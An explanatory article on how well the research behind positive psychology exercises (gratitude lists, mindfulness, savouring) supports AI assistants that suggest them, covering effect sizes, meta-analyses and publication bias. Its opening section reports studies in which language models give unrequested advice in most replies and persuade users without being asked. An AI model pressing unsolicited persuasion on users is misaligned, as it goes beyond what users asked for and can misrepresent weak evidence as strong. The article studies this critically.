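# Evidence standards for AI systems that nudge users toward better lives

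## What a wellbeing nudge from an AI system is, and how its effect is measured

A wellbeing nudge is a suggestion, prompt or framing by which a system tries to move a user toward behaviour that people think will improve that user's life, whether or not the user asked for it. General-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce these nudges in ordinary conversation, and some companies build apps mainly to deliver them. Many of the habits they encourage come from positive psychology, a movement that dates from about 1998 and studies what makes lives go well rather than what makes people ill. Researchers have tried to raise happiness with simple exercises for at least four decades, so there is a good deal of evidence on them. How well that evidence supports an assistant's recommendations depends partly on what the assistant is doing when it recommends the exercises.

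Suppose a user writes on a Friday night that she has had an awful week in which she missed a deadline, quarreled with her sister and slept very little. She doesn't ask for anything. The assistant replies that this sounds exhausting and suggests that she write down three things she is grateful for before bed, because people who do this tend to feel happier. The assistant has volunteered this suggestion, and by giving a reason it has also begun to persuade her. If she had asked what she could do to feel better, the same words would have answered a request.

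Even when a user asks for advice and sets the goal, a plain answer steers them, because whoever answers chooses which options to present. *Empathy on Demand* (Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand, 2026) asked laypeople, licensed mental health professionals and four language models how they would advise someone who had received an abusive message online. The models offered 5.6 distinct coping strategies per reply, and the humans offered 1.3. About 65% of the models' strategies involved acting on the problem, for instance by confronting or reporting the harasser, while 75% of the laypeople's involved avoiding it.

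AI models often volunteer advice. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, had models reply to Reddit posts by people seeking support. Human annotators found advice in 89% to 99% of the replies from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The next models in the same families gave advice in 55% to 81% of replies, but some of the drop may come from the method, because these models answered different posts and a language model annotated their replies. Some posters presumably wanted advice, so these figures are an upper bound on how often the models gave unrequested advice. People with a psychology background, hired to answer the first set of posts, gave advice at a similar rate (89%). The models that answered the first set rarely asked the poster anything, with questions in at most 11% of their replies.

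*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) adopts a definition of persuasion as an attempt to change or reinforce attitudes, beliefs or behaviour through communication, without coercion or deception. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) distinguishes rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning and trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information. By that distinction, the assistant's remark that grateful people "tend to feel happier" is rational persuasion only if the evidence is good, and it comes closer to misrepresentation if the evidence is weak. Researchers have started to study this kind of unprompted persuasion separately. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations on topics from Reddit, with 15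 styles of user response, and labelled the persuasive techniques that models used without being instructed to.

The remaining act happens outside the conversation. In August 2025 OpenAI announced, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, that long sessions would trigger a pop-up with the question "is this a good time for a break?", one button to keep chatting and another to mark the message as helpful. The company makes this decision once for all users, and it need not depend on what a user has written. This act comes closest to the older sense of "nudge", which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised in 2008 for changes to the setting in which people choose. Digital nudges change interface elements such as defaults or the prominence of an option. A built-in prompt is also the easiest of the four acts to test, since the company can show it to a random half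 of its users and compare the two groups. In practice researchers do not distinguish very strictly between nudging and persuading, and an assistant's suggestion usually involves some of both.

### The exercises

Psychologists call an exercise or programme of this kind a positive psychology intervention (PPI) when it aims to raise wellbeing rather than treat an illness. *Positive Psychology Progress* (Seligman, Steen and colleagues, 2005) gave several PPIs the form that later researchers know.

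- Three good things: every night for a week, the person writes down three things that went well that day and what caused each.
- Gratitude letter (or gratitude visit): the person writes to someone who was especially kind and whom they never properly thanked, then delivers the letter by hand.
- Signature strengths: the person takes a questionnaire on character, learns their top five strengths, and uses one of them in a new way every day for a week.
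- Best possible self: the person writes about a future in which everything has gone as well as it realistically could.
- Acts of kindness: the person deliberately does kind things for others, often a fixed number in a day or week.
- Mindfulness: the person practises attending to present experience, often the breath, without judging it.

Suggestions like these are common in supportive conversation. The sample lines in *HEART* (2026), a benchmark that compares humans and language models in emotional-support dialogue, include a question about whether the person has tried deep breathing or mindfulness.

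The assistant's gratitude list resembles the three good things exercise but is much less extensive. Seligman and colleagues gave participants written instructions for a week of practice and sent reminder e-mails, while the user in the example got one sentence.

### What the questionnaires ask

*Meta-analyses of positive psychology interventions* (White, Uttl and Holder, 2019) distinguishes subjective from psychological wellbeing. Subjective wellbeing covers how people feel and how satisfied they are with their lives. Psychological wellbeing is broader and concerns how people function. The psychologist Carol Ryff's model of it has six dimensions: self-acceptance, positive relations with others, autonomy, mastery of one's environment, purpose in life and personal growth. Usage varies, however. The OECD (2025), whose guidelines many national statistics offices follow, defines subjective wellbeing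 as including people's evaluations of their lives, their feelings, and "eudaimonia", the sense that one is living well and that what one does is worthwhile. Eudaimonia overlaps heavily with what White and colleagues call psychological wellbeing.

Nearly all the measures are self-reports. The British Annual Population Survey asks people to rate, from 0 to 10, how satisfied they are with their lives nowadays, how worthwhile they feel the things they do are, and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday. According to the ONS, Britain's statistics office, interviewers first tell them that there are no right or wrong answers. Trials often use longer questionnaires. Seligman and colleagues built a 20-item index in which respondents choose among graded statements. In one item, these range from being bored most of the time to being fascinated most of the time.

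Answers to the different wellbeing questions are only loosely correlated. In the 2021/22 survey data analysed in *How has UK wellbeing changed over time?* (O'Sullivan, 2024), life satisfaction correlated at 0.61 with happiness yesterday and at −0.39 with anxiety, so an exercise could change one without changing another. Many trials measure symptoms of depression or anxiety instead. The Happier Lives Institute, which evaluates charities and programmes by their effect on wellbeing, tested whether these scores can substitute for measures of happiness and satisfaction. Across therapy, other psychological programmes and cash transfers, effects on the two kinds of measure differed by only 0.02 standard deviations on average. Because the institute used a convenience sample of studies, this result supports only a rough substitution.

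### Trials and their vocabulary

The user who had an awful week will probably have a better one next week whatever she writes before bed. People complain, download apps and join studies when they are low, and low points tend to pass. In a before-and-after comparison, that recovery looks like an effect of the exercise. A randomised trial avoids this error by assigning people to conditions by chance, so that on average the groups differ only in the exercise and any natural recovery shows up in both.

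The choice of comparison group matters a lot. People in a passive control group get nothing or wait their turn, while those in an active control group do another plausible activity that gives them the same attention, effort and hope. Seligman and colleagues randomly assigned 577 adults to one of five exercises or to an active control, a week of nightly writing about early memories. Right after that week, people in every group tended to be happier, including the control group, but one week later the control group was back where it had started. With a passive control group or none at all, the experimenters could have mistaken the initial lift for an effect of the exercises.

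Participants in the same trial came from a website for the book *Authentic Happiness*, through a link labelled "Happiness Exercises", and the researchers wrote that they would not want to generalise to people who do not want to become happier. An AI assistant that answers a request for such an exercise is talking to roughly this population, but one that suggests a gratitude list to somebody venting about her sister may not be. The analysis also covered only the 411 people who completed every follow-up. Those who dropped out were similar at the start to those who stayed, and dropout rates were similar across all six groups. This is reassuring, but people who persist with an exercise through six months of questionnaires may be the ones it suits.

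Preregistering a trial means publicly fixing its hypotheses and analysis before analysing the data. Without this, researchers can ask several wellbeing questions and choose afterwards which one to feature. If an exercise does nothing and researchers test four questions at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one comes out "significant" is 1 − 0.95⁴, or nearly one in five, assuming the answers are independent. The real chance is somewhat lower because the answers correlate.

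Chance also affects the estimated size of an effect. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers reran the same trial with new people. An estimate plus or minus about two standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, a range that, recalculated for each rerun, would contain the true value 95% of the time.

### Effect sizes

Trials use different questionnaires, so researchers convert results to a common scale. The effect size d is the mean of the treated group minus the mean of the control group, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals' scores spread. Hedges' g is similar but includes a small correction for sample size. The comparison has to be with the control group. The charts in Seligman and colleagues' paper instead show effect sizes relative to each group's own starting point, which include whatever recovery would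 have happened anyway.

For small effects, the standard error of d is about √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. White and colleagues counted 59 people in Seligman's analysis who did the three good things exercise and 70 who wrote about early memories, which gives a standard error of 0.18. If a trial of that size found d = 0.2, the confidence interval would run from about −0.15 to 0.55, which is compatible with slight harm and with a large benefit. With 1,000 people in each group, it would run from 0.11 to 0.29.

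Some papers report r instead, the correlation between the outcome and a variable that is 1 for treated people and 0 for controls. With equal groups,

r = d / √(d² + 4).

The 4 comes from the half-and-half split. If the standard deviation within each group is 1, the treatment variable has a standard deviation of ½, its covariance with the outcome is d/4, and the outcome's total variance is 1 + d²/4, because the gap between the groups adds to the spread within them. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the formula. When d is small, the square root is close to 2, so r is about half of d. Readers who miss this can mistake an r of .10 for a weaker result than an equivalent d of 0.20.

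Effects measured in standard deviations are easier to picture when converted to points on a 0 to 10 scale. O'Sullivan reports a mean life satisfaction of 7.54 in 2021/22, with a variance of 3.00, which gives a standard deviation of 1.73. The Happier Lives Institute uses a standard deviation of about 2 points, the average across countries in the Gallup World Poll. It acknowledges assuming that this spread fits the population in a given trial, that all 0 to 10 wellbeing scales share it, and that different measures convert one to one.

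| d | r | Points, if SD = 1.73 | Points, if SD = 2 | Chance that a random treated person outscores a random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | .10 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 56% |
| 0.6 | .29 | 1.04 | 1.2 | 66% |

The values in the last column are approximate because they assume bell-shaped scores with equal spread, whereas actual life-satisfaction scores bunch toward the top. Each value is the normal distribution function evaluated at d/√2, so an exercise with no effect would give 50%.

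Whether d = 0.2 is a lot depends on who is asking. For one person, a third of a point is less than one step on the scale and she would struggle to notice it. Across a country it is considerable: average life satisfaction in the UK fell by 0.27 points between the 2019/20 survey and the first pandemic year. Assistants reach populations of that size, which is the best argument for caring about small effects. But these figures describe people who took part in an exercise, and a nudge only suggests one. If one user in five follows the suggestion, and it does nothing for the rest, an exercise worth d = 0.2 becomes a nudge worth 0.04, or about 0.07 points. (The one in five is purely for illustration.)

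### Demand effects

Unlike a patient in a blinded drug trial, a participant who is asked to write gratitude letters knows what treatment she is getting, and she can usually guess what the experimenters hope will happen. If she then rates her own happiness, her rating may reflect their hope. Psychologists call this a demand effect. The idea goes back to Orne, a psychiatrist and psychologist who treated the experiment as a form of communication in which the participant may perceive something quite different from what the investigator meant.

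Researchers disagree about how much this distorts results. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 effects from 52 studies in which experimenters manipulated what participants knew about the hypothesis. On average, responses shifted toward the hypothesis by g = 0.21, with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.31. This is a concern because the shift is about as large as the d = 0.2 in the table above. The effects also varied widely. The prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new study would probably fall, runs from −0.46 to 0.89, so in some settings people respond contrary to what they think the experimenter wants.

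However, in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) told a random subset of 2,254 online participants what the study was testing. This changed participants' beliefs about the hypothesis, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed their behaviour, judgments or attitudes. The experiments were preregistered, which strengthens the result, but they measured sharing money, judging a moral dilemma and attitudes toward groups. None of them asked people who had just spent a week on a happiness exercise whether they were happier, and it seems likely that people would адjust their answer to that question more easily than the amount of money they share.

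Differences in expectation between groups bias a trial. A good active control removes much of this bias, but a waiting list removes none. Ratings by other people help a little. White and colleagues' tables include a 2003 gratitude experiment in which observers rated the participants' life satisfaction, with r = .32, but only 52 people contributed and the confidence interval runs from about .05 to .55. Expectation effects are also hard to interpret, because someone who expects a gratitude list to cheer her up may really feel more cheerful, which benefits her even if the list itself contributed nothing. Researchers cannot use a single questionnaire at the end of the week to distinguish her from someone who ticked a higher number to be polite.

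## Meta-analyses of positive psychology interventions

Single trials of happiness exercises are often too small to distinguish a modest benefit from none. Psychologists have run several hundred of these trials and, since 2009, have pooled them in a series of meta-analyses. The reported average effects on wellbeing range from about 0.2 to 0.6 standard deviations. Much of this spread seems to come from which studies each meta-analysis included, how it weighted them, and what the control groups did.

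### How a random-effects average works

The simplest way to pool trials is to assume that they all measure the same true effect and differ only by chance. Each trial then gets a weight of 1/v, where v is the square of its standard error, so large trials dominate. Happiness trials differ too much in exercises, participants and questionnaires for this assumption to be plausible. Most of the meta-analyses below therefore use a random-effects model, which gives each trial its own true effect, drawn from a distribution with some mean and a standard deviation called tau (τ). Analysts estimate τ from how much more the results scatter than chance alone would produce, and weight each trial by

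w = 1 / (v + τ²).

The pooled estimate is the weighted mean of the trials' effects, calculated by multiplying each effect by its weight, w, adding the results, and dividing by the sum of the weights.

Suppose a trial with 20 people per group finds d = 0.8 and a trial with 200 per group finds d = 0.2. Their values of v are about 0.10 and 0.01. If τ is zero, the weights are 10 and 100 and the average is 0.25. If τ² is 0.114, a value from a real meta-analysis discussed below, the weights are 4.7 and 8.1 and the average rises to 0.42. The larger trial then gets less than twice the weight of the smaller one, despite having ten times the participants. The rationale is that a very large trial, however precise, measures the effect in only one setting. This weighting is sensible if the differences between small and large trials' results are unrelated to their size, but if small trials tend to exaggerate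 the effect, it gives the exaggeration more influence.

The average effect in a meta-analysis estimates the mean true effect across settings like those studied. Its confidence interval narrows as trials accumulate, even if the exercise works very well in some places and does nothing in others, so a narrow interval around 0.4 doesn't mean that a new group of users should expect an effect of 0.4. Averaging also can't remove errors the trials share. If participants in most of the trials rated themselves happier partly to please the experimenter, the pooled estimate includes that bias.

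### Estimates from 2009 to 2021

Sin and Lyubomirsky (2009), in *Enhancing Well-Being and Alleviating Depressive Symptoms With Positive Psychology Interventions*, combined results from 51 interventions tested on 4,266 people. They included studies of any activity meant mainly to build positive feelings, thoughts or behaviour, if the study had a comparison group and measured wellbeing or depression before and after. Studies did not have to be randomised. The interventions ranged from gratitude lists to months of individual therapy. The mean effect was r = .29 for wellbeing (49 studies) and r = .31 for depression (25 studies), or about 0.61 and 0.65 standard deviations, the largest averages in this literature.

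Both are unweighted averages, so a forgiveness therapy study with 12 participants (r = .84) counts as much as Seligman and colleagues' analysis of 411 people (r = .06). White and colleagues later reanalysed these studies and found much smaller effects.

Sin and Lyubomirsky also illustrated r = .29 by writing that 65 of 100 people who do an exercise would "experience gains" in wellbeing, against 35 of 100 who don't. This is too generous. The figures come from adding half of r to 50% for people who do an exercise and subtracting it for those who don't. They describe how many people in each group would score in the upper half of the two groups combined, and people in the lower half may have improved too. If scores are normally distributed, a d of 0.61 also implies a split closer to 62 and 38.

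Bolier, Haverman and colleagues (2013), in *Positive psychology interventions*, applied stricter rules. They included only peer-reviewed studies that randomised individuals and tested an intervention developed explicitly within positive psychology, and they excluded mindfulness, physical exercise, forgiveness therapy and life review. That left 39 studies with 6,139 participants. The average effect was d = 0.34 for subjective wellbeing, 0.20 for psychological wellbeing and 0.23 for depression. Two studies account for much of the effect on subjective wellbeing, including an experiment in which students wrote about positive experiences for three days (d = 1.30). Without the outliers, the three averages fall to 0.26, 0.17 and 0.18.

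Bolier and colleagues attribute the drop since 2009 to randomisation, the narrower definition and the newer studies. They don't mention that they weighted their studies while Sin and Lyubomirsky did not, a difference that probably also contributed.

They also scored each study on six quality criteria, and none met all six. Only three of the 39 studies analysed everyone assigned, including dropouts. In the two largest trials, both of which recruited online, about three quarters of participants had dropped out by the first measurement after the exercise. For depression, the average effect was 0.47 in low-quality studies and 0.15 in medium-quality ones. For subjective wellbeing, the averages were 0.29 and 0.40, so poor quality doesn't explain all of the reported benefits. Studies that recruited online had the smallest average effects on wellbeing, 0.06 for subjective and 0.09 for psychological,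 and neither was distinguishable from zero. However, these averages come from only two and five studies respectively, and the differences between recruitment methods could be due to chance.

Schueller, Kashdan and Parks objected in *Synthesizing positive psychological interventions* that Bolier's definition was too narrow. They argued that by requiring explicit ties to positive psychology, Bolier and colleagues excluded many studies that used the same techniques to reach the same outcomes, and drew a boundary that matches neither research nor practice in the field. This seems right as a point about definitions, since a gratitude list has the same effect whichever movement the experimenter cites. Bolier's list is also inconsistent, because it includes a 1980 study of rehearsing positive statements, from long before the movement began. But the objection doesn't show that the average effect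 was too low, which depends on what the excluded studies found and how well they were run.

In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological interventions to improve mental wellbeing*, van Agteren, Iasiello and colleagues (2021) included psychological interventions of every tradition and reported each kind separately, which avoided much of the boundary problem. They identified 419 randomised trials with 53,288 participants and could pool 393 of the trials. Each trial had to measure wellbeing with a validated questionnaire of more than one item and have a control group that was not doing anything meant to improve mental health. In the general population, the average effect was g = 0.20 for single positive psychology exercises (74 trials), 0.28 for programmes that combine several exercises (64 trials), and 0.42 for mindfulness (56 trials).

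The effects faded over time. Across all kinds of intervention in the general population, the average effect was 0.28 right after the programme, 0.23 at three months, 0.15 at six months and 0.10 at a year, when the interval around the estimate included zero. The average effect was 0.20 for programmes that lasted less than a week and 0.32 for those that lasted over a month.

Van Agteren and colleagues removed individual studies that "caused considerable heterogeneity" before pooling the rest. This keeps extreme results from distorting the average, but it makes the trials look more alike than they are in the full literature. They report that only 18% of the variation among single-exercise trials reflected real differences rather than chance. That figure would presumably have been higher with the outliers included. They also grade the evidence on single exercises as high in the text but moderate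 in the table of results.

*Effectiveness of positive psychology interventions* (Carr et al., 2021) pooled 347 studies with over 72,000 participants from 41 countries, including children, adults and people with clinical problems. It found an effect of g = 0.39 on wellbeing, with larger effects on anxiety (0.62) and stress (0.58). The people who benefited most had clinical problems, lived in non-western countries and took part in longer individual or group therapy. The average programme had ten sessions over six weeks, so 0.39 is not an estimate of the benefit of a tip from a chatbot.

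Carr later led a review that pooled 198 meta-analyses, drawing on 4,065 primary studies with about half a million participants. The effect on wellbeing was again small to medium. However, the review defined positive psychology interventions broadly enough to include yoga and physical exercise, and averaging results a second time doesn't correct the flaws in badly run trials, however many participants they had.

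### A network of 183 trials

Few trials compare habits directly, which makes it hard to know which one to recommend. *A systematic review and network meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials* (Wilkie, Fisher and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*) addressed this by combining 183 trials covering 22,811 adults without diagnosed conditions. The researchers preregistered the review and searched the literature up to March 2023. Like van Agteren and colleagues, they excluded single-question measures. They also excluded studies that measured only a reduction in symptoms such as anxiety.

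A network meta-analysis can compare two interventions that no trial has tested against each other, provided both have been compared with a third condition. If mindfulness beats no treatment by 0.44 and exercise beats no treatment by 0.42, mindfulness should beat exercise by about 0.02. This indirect estimate is less certain than either of the two estimates behind it, because it carries the errors of both. Where direct trials exist, the model combines them with the indirect evidence. For mindfulness against exercise, the combined estimate is 0.03, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.20. Wilkie and colleagues compared 11 interventions and a control condition, which makes 66 possible pairs, and had only indirect evidence for 38 of them.

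The subtraction is valid only if the trials are alike in everything else that affects the result, an assumption called transitivity. If the mindfulness trials had recruited stressed students and the exercise trials contented pensioners, the difference between 0.44 and 0.42 would reflect the people as well as the programmes. Wilkie and colleagues excluded some kinds of intervention for this reason, including programmes that build social ties, because the few trials varied widely in content and nearly all involved older adults. The most thorough comparison available therefore has no estimate for social programmes, although "spend time with friends" is one of the most natural suggestions for an assistant to make.

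The table gives their main results. All effects are in standard deviations, relative to control groups that received no intervention, were on a waiting list for it, received their usual care or did something passive such as sitting still.

| Intervention | Effect | 95% interval | Trial arms | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise plus a psychological component | 0.73 | 0.27 to 1.20 | 3 | 106 |
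| Yoga | 0.49 | 0.26 to 0.73 | 14 | 329 |
| Compassion training | 0.45 | 0.26 to 0.63 | 17 | 1,019 |
| Mindfulness | 0.44 | 0.35 to 0.54 | 72 | 4,610 |
| Exercise | 0.42 | 0.26 to 0.57 | 33 | 1,778 |
| Single positive psychology exercise | 0.41 | 0.23 to 0.58 | 20 | 1,435 |
| Mixed psychological approaches | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.56 | 25 | 1,281 |
| Acceptance and commitment therapy | 0.39 | 0.03 to 0.75 | 5 | 753 |
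| Several positive psychology exercises | 0.31 | 0.04 to 0.58 | 8 | 441 |
| Education about health or psychology | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 | 15 | 2,160 |
| Time in nature | 0.05 | −0.38 to 0.47 | 4 | 123 |

Exercise combined with a psychological component ranked first, but the estimate rests on three trial arms and 106 people, which is weak support for an assistant recommending the combination to everyone. One trial tested "awe walks", one combined meditation with brisk walking, and one offered walking groups with positive psychology coaching. Two of the three had a high risk of bias. Only one compared the combination with a control group, in a ten-minute session, and its own result (0.83, with an interval from −0.07 to 1.72) is compatible with no effect. The rest of the evidence was indirect, drawn from comparisons across the network of trials. Wilkie and colleagues acknowledge these limits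 and call for larger trials.

Below the top row, the ranking is mostly noise. The only two interventions in the network that differed significantly from each other were the exercise combination and time in nature. Single exercises came out slightly ahead of programmes that combine several, the reverse of what van Agteren and colleagues found, but the intervals overlap too much for either ordering to mean much. These data don't support an assistant telling a user that mindfulness is better for her than jogging.

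The quality of the trials is a bigger problem than the ranking. Wilkie and colleagues judged 12 of the 183 trials (7%) to have a low risk of bias and 110 (60%) to have a high risk, with "some concerns" about the remaining 61. Randomisation was usually fine, but only a third of the trials analysed everyone they had assigned. All but 31% fell short of a low risk of selective reporting, in many cases because the researchers gave no information about an analysis plan fixed in advance. Wilkie and colleagues couldn't estimate lasting effects because too few trials had followed people up. They graded the certainty of the evidence as moderate for 71% of the comparisons in the network and as low or very low for the rest.

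Trials with larger standard errors, generally the smaller ones, also tended to report larger effects. If small and large trials differed only by chance, the small trials' results would vary more but scatter evenly around the same average. The asymmetry was statistically significant (p < 0.001), and adding seven unpublished trials did not eliminate it.

Wilkie and colleagues nonetheless concluded that publication bias was unlikely to have influenced their results much, because most estimates changed little in separate sensitivity checks. They reran the network without the high-risk trials, without the small trials, with only measures of subjective wellbeing, and with the unpublished trials included. There were two exceptions. Programmes of several positive psychology exercises were no longer distinguishable from control without the high-risk trials, and the estimate for acceptance and commitment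 therapy fell from 0.39 to 0.22 without the small trials.

These checks are useful, but the one for small trials is weak. Wilkie and colleagues set the cut-off at the lower quartile of their own sample, so a trial counted as small only if it had fewer than 45 participants in total. A trial with 23 people in each group stayed in, even though its standard error of about 0.29 means it can reach statistical significance only if it finds an effect of nearly 0.6 or more. A trial needs roughly 200 people, more than four times the cut-off, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4. If researchers tend to publish the small trials that happened to succeed, many of those trials would stay in the analysis and inflate the average. Leaving out the high-risk trials helps more, although the reviewers still had some concerns about most of the 73 that remain.

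### How much the effect varies between settings

Wilkie and colleagues estimated τ at 0.338 for the network, which is nearly as large as the average effects themselves. A prediction interval turns this into a statement about new settings. If true effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie within 1.96 τ of the mean, so for single positive psychology exercises the range is

0.41 ± 1.96 × 0.338, or about −0.25 to 1.07.

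The confidence interval for the same exercises, 0.23 to 0.58, is much narrower because it reflects only uncertainty about the mean. Adding that uncertainty to the prediction interval would widen it slightly, to between −0.27 and 1.09. On the same assumptions, the true average effect would be below zero in about 11% of settings and below 0.2 in about 27%.

A company that adds a gratitude prompt to its assistant is creating a new and rather unusual setting. Going by these figures alone, the prompt would probably help those who take it up, might help them a lot, and has perhaps a one in nine chance of leaving them slightly worse off on average than no prompt. These odds are rough. The value of τ comes from the entire network, which includes everything from yoga to therapy, and the effects of single exercises may vary less. Some of the apparent variation also reflects differences in questionnaires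 and trial quality rather than in how well the exercises work. On the other hand, the calculation assumes the mean of 0.41 is accurate, and if bias has inflated it, the whole range should be lower.

Bolier and colleagues' data show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. For subjective wellbeing, they estimated τ² at 0.04, so τ is 0.2, and the prediction interval around their mean of 0.34 runs from about −0.1 to 0.8.

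### Comparison groups and single exercises

In most of these meta-analyses, the effect shrinks when the control group is given something to do. Sin and Lyubomirsky's average effect for wellbeing was r = .37 against no treatment, .18 against placebo activities and .14 against neutral ones. For depression, it fell from .35 against no treatment to .08 against placebo. Van Agteren and colleagues found an effect of 0.34 in the general population when controls only waited or filled in questionnaires, and 0.18 when they had some other comparison condition. The latter effect is about the size of the average demand effect described earlier.

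Trials with different control groups may differ in other ways too, so attention and expectation don't necessarily explain the whole gap. But the gap is consistent, and more recent evidence points the same way. In *Effectiveness of savoring interventions*, Chen, Tung and colleagues (2026) pooled 20 randomised trials of savouring, the practice of deliberately noticing and prolonging pleasant experiences. The average effect across emotional outcomes was g = 0.51, and several tests found little sign of publication bias. But the estimate was 0.47 lower against active controls than against passive ones. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .068), so Chen and colleagues report no moderation. However, a difference nearly as large as the average effect is too large to dismiss because of a non-significant result from only 20 trials.

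Wilkie and colleagues' network meta-analysis has no placebo condition, so its figures belong with the higher estimates. The closest substitute is education about health or psychology, which outperformed control by 0.26. Single positive psychology exercises outperformed education by 0.15, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.42. Education may itself do some good, which makes it an imperfect placebo. Even so, over half of the exercises' 0.41 advantage over control could come from taking part in something worthwhile, with the particular exercise mattering less.

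A user who gets no gratitude prompt from an assistant still gets some other reply, such as sympathy, a question about her sister or help with a missed deadline. A trial with an active control comes closer to this situation than one with a waiting list, so its smaller effect is more relevant to assistants.

The averages for "positive psychology interventions" also cover many things that an assistant wouldn't suggest in passing. In Sin and Lyubomirsky's data, individual therapy had a mean r of .50 for wellbeing, while exercises that people did on their own had a mean r of .20 for wellbeing and only .09 for depression. For the eight samples in their table where the intervention was gratitude alone, the unweighted average is r = .08, or d = 0.16, and weighting by sample size hardly changes it. Van Agteren and colleagues ran separate analyses for "three good things", gratitude, "best possible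 self", character strengths and pleasurable experiences. They rated the evidence on all five as low in quality, and only the strengths exercises had an effect that was both statistically significant and large enough to meet their standard for a meaningful effect. The exercises that are easiest for assistants and apps to recommend are thus among those with the weakest support in the pooled data.

Brief self-affirmation exercises, in which people typically reflect on values that matter to them, look a little better. *The impact of self-affirmation interventions on well-being* (2025) combined 129 tests from 67 articles. The average effect on general wellbeing was 0.29 in nonclinical populations, and the benefits appeared to last. Because the analysis included only published articles, its estimate is exposed to the same publication bias as the others.

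Nearly all of this evidence concerns how people say they feel. McGrath, Rashid and Niemiec searched for trials of exercises that build on personal strengths and found 418 studies. Only 29 articles compared groups on what participants did, and the average effect was g = 0.32. Developers who hope a nudge will get people to call their friends more often or keep exercising have far fewer relevant trials to go on than the size of this literature would lead them to expect.

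## How small studies and publication bias inflate the estimates

In Wilkie and colleagues' network of trials, smaller trials tended to report larger effects, a pattern known as a small-study effect. A common cause is publication bias, which occurs when positive results are more likely to be published than null ones. Publication bias inflates the average effect in any literature, but it does so far more when trials are small, because a small trial of a modestly useful exercise can reach statistical significance only by overestimating the benefit.

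### What happens when only significant results appear

Suppose a gratitude exercise has a true effect on wellbeing of d = 0.2, and many researchers test it, each with 20 people doing the exercise and 20 controls. The standard error is √(1/20 + 1/20), or 0.32, so a trial has to find an effect of about 1.96 × 0.32 = 0.62, three times the true effect, to be statistically significant. About 9% of the trials will find one that large by luck, and their average result will be about 0.77. If journals publish only those trials, readers will think the exercise works nearly four times as well as it does, even though no researcher did anything wrong.

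The table shows the same calculation for larger trials. The last column is based on the more realistic assumption that journals publish every significant benefit and a quarter of the other results.

| People per group | Smallest significant d | Share of trials that reach it | Average of the significant results | Average if a quarter of the rest also appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.62 | 9% | 0.77 | 0.32 |
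| 50 | 0.39 | 17% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 52% | 0.28 | 0.25 |

Pooling the published trials doesn't fix this. If researchers run 100 trials with 20 people per group and ten with 200, and journals publish only the significant ones, about nine small trials and five large ones will appear. A simple average of those 14 results is 0.59. Weighting them by precision brings it down to 0.35, which is better but still well above 0.2. (Sin and Lyubomirsky's simple average for wellbeing was 0.61. The match is a coincidence, but it shows that an average of that size is compatible with a much smaller true effect.)

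### P-hacking

Selective publication hides whole trials, and p-hacking distorts the ones that do appear. P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting whichever gives a significant result. For example, a researcher might drop a few participants whose data weaken the result, stop recruiting once the result looks good, or measure several kinds of wellbeing and write the paper around the one that improved most.

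If an exercise raises four wellbeing scores by 0.2 standard deviations each, and the scores correlate at 0.5, the largest of the four estimates will average about 0.43 in a trial with 20 people per group and 0.27 in a trial with 200 per group. Reporting only the largest estimate is a form of p-hacking, and it makes small trials show larger effects than large ones even if journals publish every trial.

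Researchers in this field have many outcomes to choose from. One trial of professional coaching in White and colleagues' data had 37 participants and eight wellbeing measures, with effects ranging from r = .07 to r = .40. White and colleagues averaged the measures within each trial, which avoids selecting the best one, but they could average only what the original researchers had reported.

Researchers can look for p-hacking with a p-curve, a plot of the significant p-values in a literature. A real effect produces many very small p-values, while p-hacking tends to produce values just under .05. *Oral language interventions can improve language outcomes in children with neurodevelopmental disorders*, a meta-analysis, applied the method to 24 significant results and found no bunching near .05. The same analysis estimated the studies' power at about 43%, so fewer than half of such studies should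 reach significance. The reviewers warned that the method can perform poorly when true effects differ between studies, as they do for happiness exercises.

### Detecting the problem

A funnel plot shows each study as a dot, with the effect on the horizontal axis and the standard error on the vertical axis, and the most precise studies at the top. Chance alone produces a symmetrical funnel that widens toward the bottom. If small null results are missing, the funnel has a gap at the bottom on the side of no effect. Analysts often disagree about whether a plot has a gap, and a gap can have causes other than missing studies.

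Egger's regression replaces the eye with a test. It fits the line

d = a + b × SE,

giving precise studies more weight, and tests whether the slope b differs from zero. In the example of 14 published trials, the slope is about 2.3. The test needs many studies to work. *Does Omega-3 Help After All in Autism Spectrum Disorder?* found no significant asymmetry for any of its five outcomes, but with only six to 12 studies per outcome its authors cautioned against reading much into that. The test can also raise false alarms, because the usual formula for the standard error of d includes d itself, so a study that happens to find a large effect also gets a slightly larger standard error. The analysts of the oral language trials avoided this problem by computing the variances from sample size alone.

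The fail-safe N, which the psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed, starts from a different question: how many unpublished null studies would it take to make the pooled result non-significant? If Z is each study's effect divided by its standard error and k is the number of studies, then

N = (ΣZ)² / 2.71 − k.

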